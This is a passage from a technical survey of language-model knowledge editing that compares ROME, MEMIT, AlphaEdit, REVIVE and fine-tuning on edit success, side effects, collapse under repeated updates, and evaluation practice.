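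Using the same layers for every fact seems to lower the success rate only slightly. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited single facts with a corrected version of ROME and compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for a whole test set. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, choosing a layer for each fact gave a success rate of 100%, and the best fixed layer gave 98.7%. On WikiBio, a set of biographical facts, the rates were 89.0% and 82.6%, while the layer chosen by tracing gave only 68.9%. The same comparison in Gemma3-12B gave 93.0%, 85.4% and 68.2%, in the same order. Because tracing doesn't reliably find the best fixed layer, Datta and colleagues propose estimating it from gradients, without making trial edits.

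Tracing a single fact also gives unstable results. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the layer identified for the Eiffel Tower's location moves from 16 to 12 or 20 when the prompt is reworded. Averaging smooths out this variation, but the averages differ between closely related models. *Moir* (2026), which still uses average tracing to choose MEMIT's layers, reports that the peak in the model Qwen3 moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It would therefore be sensible to treat the traced range as a starting point for each new model and try a few neighbouring ranges before a large edit.

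### One layer or several?

Comparisons between ROME and MEMIT usually change two things at once, the formula and the number of layers. Gupta and colleagues separated them in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. They treat spreading as an extra step that one can add to either formula or leave out. Their batch version of ROME, called EMMET, has the update

$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}} = R\,\big(K_1^{\top}C_0^{-1}K_1\big)^{-1}K_1^{\top}C_0^{-1}$$

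which reduces to ROME's when there is only one fact. A standard matrix identity puts MEMIT's update in the same form:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\,\big(I + K_1^{\top}C_0^{-1}K_1\big)^{-1}K_1^{\top}C_0^{-1}$$

The only difference is the identity matrix $I$. Gupta and colleagues add $0.1\,I$ in its place for stability, which makes EMMET algebraically the same as MEMIT with a $C_0$ ten times smaller. This fits their finding that the two methods reach the same best score, but EMMET needs a larger weight on the old keys to get there.

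For single edits, spreading the change over several layers made almost no difference. On 1,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 92.3 overall whether it edited one layer or six. The scores were 89.5 and 89.9 in GPT-2 XL, and 90.9 and 90.6 in Llama-2-7B.

Editing one layer was enough for batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B. Beyond those sizes, spreading the change over several layers improved the results in the first two models but not in Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues also found GPT-J easier to edit than the other models, so MEMIT's original results on it may overstate how well the method works.

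Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that spreading the change across layers does harm. Without changing any weights, they added each layer's share alone to that layer's MLP output and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 1. The other layers' shares raised it less the further the layer was from the last, and the first layer's share raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models.

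This isn't a fair test of a joint scheme. The first layer's share is only a fifth or a sixth of the change by design, while the last layer was tested with all of it. We also shouldn't expect a sixth of the change to produce a sixth of the probability, since a new object may overtake the old one only when most of the change is in place. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) gives a clear example of a joint effect, though on the model's confidence, a side effect of editing, rather than on the success of edits. MEMIT's full update to five layers reduced the spread of the confidence measure to 0.62 of its original value, while any one layer's update alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03.

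Li and colleagues have a better argument about direction. Gradient descent finds a vector that works when we add it after the last edited layer. If we add part of it several layers earlier, the layers in between process it first, so a different vector might work better there. When Li and colleagues ran gradient descent separately for each layer, the vectors for layers farther from the last edited layer were less similar to MEMIT's shares. Each vector also raised the new object's probability by nearly 1 on its own.

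They then wrote such a vector into every layer in turn, stopping gradient descent at each one once the new object was probable enough. In Llama-3-8B, gradient descent took an average of 25 steps at the first layer, 11.1 at the second, 0.6 at the third and none at the last two. Two layers were enough, so their method, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), edits only the first and last layers of MEMIT's range and computes a separate change for each.

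With 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 65.65 to 99.57 and its specificity from 51.6 to 83.8. Much of this gain comes from avoiding the collapse that repeated updates cause in standard MEMIT. Efficacy rose only from 98.6 to 99.7 on GPT-J, where standard MEMIT had degraded less, and from 79.2 to 79.6 on Llama-2-13B. For the three main models, Li and colleagues took the standard MEMIT scores from another paper instead of running the method themselves.

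The advantage is smaller for a single large batch, which is what MEMIT was designed for. The table gives the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits made in one update, and the overall score calculated from them.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
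| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-J | BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 75.9 |

BLUE writes the new facts more strongly in all three models, but it also disturbs more neighbouring facts. On GPT-J, the loss outweighs the gain. The results show that MEMIT's equal division is not the best available, at least for Llama-3-8B. BLUE changes both the number of layers and how it computes each layer's change, so the results don't show that spreading the change across layers is itself the problem.

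### Is the old fact gone?

If a strong addition at a few layers can override the rest of the model, the old fact might survive an edit. To look for it, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used MEMIT to write 1,000 false facts into a model in one batch. They then trained a mask that sets a small share of the entries in the last edited layer's matrix to zero, chosen so that the model would prefer the original objects again. They applied the same mask to a model with 1,000 different edits.

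The mask removed between 4.5% and 8.8% of the entries, depending on the model. With the mask, the original object was more probable than the false one on the new edits in 74% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 78% in Llama-3.2-3B and 70% in Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the figures were 7%, 0.2% and 0%. The mask was not trained on these facts, so the original answers must still have been in the model. But the mask also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 10.8 to 12.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

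Holmov and colleagues also estimated how much each attention and MLP output contributed to the score of the new object. The edited MLPs contributed only a little more than before. Attention in later layers, roughly 25 to 35 in GPT-2 XL and 17 to 22 in Llama-3.2-3B, contributed much more, and the mask removed most or all of that increase. They conclude that edits succeed by "hijacking attention" and suppressing the original fact.

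MEMIT writes at the last token of the subject, but the model predicts the object at the end of the prompt. When other words come in between, a transformer can carry the new information across only through attention, a route Meng and colleagues described in 2022. The new finding is that attention contributes much more to an edited fact than to one the model learned in training, and that one small mask can undo most edits by reducing this contribution. The evidence that edits can't succeed by another route is weaker for MEMIT, because Holmov and colleagues tested this only with ROME. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

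After a MEMIT update, the edited matrices return a different value for the subject's key. But the study is strong evidence that, in most cases, the model still holds the original fact in a form it can recover. This fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that an edit at one layer can override information from others. For the 22% to 30% of edits that the mask failed to reverse, the original fact may be gone, or the mask may have missed what was suppressing it. MEMIT is therefore a poor tool for deleting private or dangerous information, since someone with access to the weights might be able to recover it.

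## Testing the edited model

### The comparison at 10,000 edits

In their main test, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J with each of four editors, and into GPT-NeoX with MEMIT alone.

| Model | Editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
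| GPT-J | MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | none | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

MEMIT has the best overall score by a wide margin, but specificity on GPT-J falls from 83.5 to 73.7, a net loss of about 12% of the neighbouring facts that the model got right before the edits.

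ROME's three main scores are all about 50, which is what choosing between the two objects at random would give. Its consistency of 3.3 means the model's text about a subject has almost nothing to do with the new object. ROME has wrecked the model, yet its overall score is more than twice that of unedited GPT-J. The fluency score doesn't reflect the damage because the text isn't repetitive. Fine-tuning writes slightly more facts than MEMIT, but the model then repeats itself so much that fluency falls by half. MEND's specificity is high because it leaves GPT-J almost unchanged.

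On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT scored 96.7 for efficacy, fine-tuning 69.6, ROME 21.0 and MEND 19.4. Unedited GPT-J scored 26.4, so ROME and MEND did worse than no edit.

Meng and colleagues also ran the CounterFact test at 17 sizes, from one fact to 10,000. MEND worked for one edit, declined rapidly from six and lost all efficacy before 1,000. ROME worked up to ten edits and began to degrade at 32. In small batches, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but with slightly lower specificity, probably because it fits each target exactly.

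The test was not entirely fair to the other methods. ROME inserted facts one at a time, but a later version that inserts them in batches matches MEMIT at this scale. ROME's original code also computes keys inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues use a corrected version in their tests. Fine-tuning changed only layer 21, the best layer for single edits, with a weight decay chosen for 10,000 edits. Meng and colleagues argue that one layer was enough because efficacy was nearly perfect. That shows the layer could store the facts, but changing a different layer might have done less damage.

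MEMIT was also slow. It took 7.44 hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with 12.29 hours for ROME, 29 minutes for fine-tuning, and 98 seconds for MEND (not counting the training of its networks).

MEMIT beat fine-tuning and MEND on each of 27 relations with at least 300 facts. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and the sport an athlete plays was hard to change with any of the editors. When a batch mixed two relations, the score was close to the average of the scores for editing them separately.

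### Letting the model answer freely

These scores don't measure whether a user who asks a question would get the new answer. To find out, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. One question is who Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). They edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly, scored each edit in two ways, and restored the original weights before the next edit.

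Researchers usually give the edited model only the question, feed it the correct answer's tokens as it predicts each next one, and count the matches up to the length of that answer. In a realistic test, they add instructions to the question, let the model continue from its own output until it stops, and have another language model judge the whole answer.

On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's success rate on single edits was 0.967 under the usual test and 0.649 under the realistic one. On rewordings, the rate fell from 0.886 to 0.566. The choice of questions explains little of this, since the success rate also fell from 0.982 to 0.803 on zsRE and from 0.998 to 0.882 on CounterFact.

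Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions. MEMIT's score fell by 6 points when they added instructions, by 12 when they made the model continue from its own tokens, and by 8 when they replaced token matching with a judge. Letting the answer run to its natural end lowered the score by another 18. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" or adding that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Gradient descent on the target vector optimizes only for the new object and not for what comes after it, which may be why the model doesn't stop there.

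The results were far worse when edits accumulated. After MEMIT added 1,000 QAEdit facts one at a time, its success rate with free answers was 0.2% on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and zero on Llama-3-8B. Even under the usual scoring, it was below 6%. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in one batch, but fewer than 30% of the answers were correct. Single edits succeed 65% of the time under similar scoring, so more than half of the failures appear only when facts share a model.

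### Updating the same model repeatedly

The clearest evidence that repeated updates are the problem comes from GPT-J. When MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts in one update, efficacy was 98.9 and specificity was 73.7. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote the same number in 100 rounds of 100. Efficacy was then 54.0 and specificity 53.6, close to ROME's chance-level scores. Over those rounds, the size of one edited matrix (its L2 norm) grew from 106 to 20,947.

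In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one at a time, and kept testing the earlier ones. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits while the edited layers drifted from their original weights. After about 1,400 edits, the distance from the original weights jumped, and the model abruptly forgot most of the edits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layers had changed so much that the rest of the network could no longer use their output.

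Models edited with ROME declined faster and forgot roughly three times as many facts, and sometimes a single edit broke the model. Such an edit did the same damage when it was the first one ROME applied to a fresh model. With MEMIT, the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless on its own, so the collapse must depend on earlier updates.

Larger batches mean fewer updates, but batches may become too large. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports writing 4,096 CounterFact facts into one layer of Llama-3-8B. Four successive batches of 1,024 gave the best overall score. A single batch of 4,096 gave the worst efficacy and generalization, although larger batches protected neighbouring facts better. Yang and colleagues tested no batch larger than 1,000, so the QAEdit result is consistent with this.

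Another, simpler explanation for the advantage of 1,024 is that Yoon and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, the weight on old keys, at that batch size, and a batch four times larger may have needed a different value. The choice of $\lambda$ greatly affected the overall score, which was 73.5 at 10,000, 86.5 at 50,000 and 50.4 at 500,000.

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether MEMIT survives repeated updates. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* reports that after 1,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%, but Mistral-7B ended at 24.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and specificity looked normal. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, saw no collapse on GPT-J. MEMIT kept every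 earlier edit and left unrelated facts intact, while ROME failed by the 25th edit in the same sequence.

The studies used different models, batch sizes and measures. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, supply two further MEMIT results for comparison.

| Source | Model | Edits | Result with MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | GPT-J | number not stated | no loss |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J | 2,000, one at a time | collapse from about 1,400 |
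| Fang and colleagues | GPT-J | 2,000 in batches of 100 | efficacy 98.6, specificity 63.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-J | 10,000 in batches of 100 | efficacy 54.0, specificity 53.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | efficacy 65.7, specificity 51.6 |
| *Sequential knowledge editing* | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 in batches of 100 | MMLU 60.5% |
| *Sequential knowledge editing* | Mistral-7B | 1,000 in batches of 100 | MMLU 24.3% |

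The GPT-J results are consistent, because the model tolerates a short sequence of edits and collapses later when edits are made in batches than when they are made one at a time. Singh's test may also have been mild, because weak updates do less damage and MEMIT's efficacy on single CounterFact edits in the same project was only 46%, compared with 99% for ROME. Llama-3-8B breaks down sooner than GPT-J.

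*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also found that MEMIT harms Mistral more than Qwen. After 3,000 zsRE edits, the average score on five general tests fell from 44.8 to 18.1 on Mistral and from 58.5 to 47.9 on Qwen. Nobody has explained why Qwen holds up better. The cause could as easily be the settings used for each model as the model itself, so the number of edits that is safe for one model is a poor guide to the number that is safe for another.

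When new facts arrive every month, the simplest precaution is to keep the original weights and the list of facts, and solve for old and new facts together each time instead of applying each update on top of the last. The old target vectors remain valid because the starting model is the same, so the matrix update has to be repeated, but the much slower gradient descent is needed only for the new facts.

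### Two ways to limit the damage

AlphaEdit, the method of Fang and colleagues, forbids changes that MEMIT merely discourages, because small errors on old keys add up over many rounds. It first finds the directions that old keys hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are below 0.01, and they form the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$. The product $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$ projects any update onto those directions:

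$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

Here $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so the update also avoids disturbing those edits. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the update would map every old key to zero and leave its output unchanged. In practice they are only small, so the protection is approximate. The protection also makes it impossible to edit a key made up entirely of protected directions.

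After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B had an efficacy of 98.9 and a specificity of 67.9 with AlphaEdit, well above MEMIT's scores. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same figures, 99.3 and 69.0. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable through 3,000 and degraded after about 5,000. They point out that the set of unused directions is finite and that AlphaEdit computes it only once, from a fixed sample.

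AlphaEdit doesn't work on every model either. On Qwen2.5-7B, where MEMIT did little harm, AlphaEdit reduced MMLU to 27.5% after 1,000 edits.

REVIVE, from Zhang and colleagues, protects directions in the weights instead of directions in the keys. It starts from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

Each term takes the part of the input along $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs it along $u_i$. The terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ seem to matter most for general ability. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama-3-8B's MLP matrices from only the largest terms, which together account for 5% of the sum of the $\sigma_i$, the model kept about 63% of its performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Random changes to these dominant directions also did more harm than equally large changes elsewhere. During 2,000 MEMIT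 edits, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their starting directions, and performance collapsed at about the same time.

REVIVE lets MEMIT compute its update as usual, then removes every part that reads from or writes to the $k$ dominant directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top})$$

$U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the first $k$ output and input directions, where $k is the smallest number for which the first $k$ values of $\sigma_i$ together reach a chosen share of the total. Unlike AlphaEdit, this filter needs no sample of text, and it restricts what an update can write as well as which inputs trigger it.

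With REVIVE, 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J in rounds of 100 gave an efficacy of 97.6, a generalization of 87.8 and a specificity of 66.5. The overall score works out to 81.8, against 53.4 without REVIVE and 85.8 for a single joint update. The matrix norm stayed at 163, compared with 20,947 without REVIVE. On Llama-3-8B, GLUE scores fell close to zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and by 8,000 with AlphaEdit, while models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance after 10,000. Zhang and colleagues did not test REVIVE on Qwen or Mistral, or let the models answer freely, which are the conditions that revealed the weaknesses of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

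### Fine-tuning reconsidered

Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning looks weak in editing research because researchers have run it badly. The usual code trains on each fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next without coming back. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times. On 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B, switching to repeated passes alone raised the efficacy of one fine-tuning method from 75.3 to 99.7. Averaging the gradient over several facts at each step then reduced the harm to the model's general ability.

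They also tried every layer of the model and five choices of weights within each. The model could learn the facts with almost any choice, but editing the MLP matrices in later layers usually did the least harm. For Llama-3-8B they chose the second MLP matrix of layer 22, the same kind of matrix that MEMIT edits but much later in the network. The table compares the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 3,000 zsRE edits, scored on free answers. "Ability" is the average on the five general tests.

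| Method | Llama-3-8B: efficacy | Ability | Mistral-7B: efficacy | Ability | Qwen2.5-7B: efficacy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 59.1 |

LocFT-BF was also faster, taking 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.9 for MEMIT. It wrote 100,000 facts into the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with an efficacy of 99.8, while the model's general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

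This is strong evidence against treating fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but it doesn't show which method is better for a single large batch. LocFT-BF trains on every fact again in each pass, whereas sequential editing is MEMIT's worst case. On CounterFact rewordings, MEMIT did better on Llama-3-8B (48.5 against 33.2), apparently because its random openings prepare it for irrelevant text before the question. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't score answers about similar subjects, and specificity was one of fine-tuning's main failures in 2022.

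### Checks to run on an edited model

Every check needs the same measurement on the unedited model, and after repeated updates it needs repeating at each round.

1. Ask the edited questions with the instructions that users will see, let the model finish, and judge the whole answer.
2. Reword the questions, and also turn them into sentences to complete. Gupta and colleagues found that about 70% of successful zsRE edits failed this second test. After an edit set Martha Neumark's birth year to 1904, GPT-2 XL answered the question correctly but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.
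3. Ask about similar subjects, using facts that the original model knew. An unrelated question is too easy a test.
4. Retest a sample from every earlier batch. When Yang and colleagues wrote 100 facts into Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, success on the first batch had already dropped sharply by the end.
5. Test general ability with something like MMLU, since edit success can stay at 1.00 in a model that has lost it. If the model has to refuse harmful requests, test refusals too: Suresh and Hariharan found that they deteriorated after many AlphaEdit edits. If it works with retrieved documents, include conflicting ones. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, 1,000 MEMIT edits cost Qwen only two points on MMLU, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 45% on questions that came with one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document.
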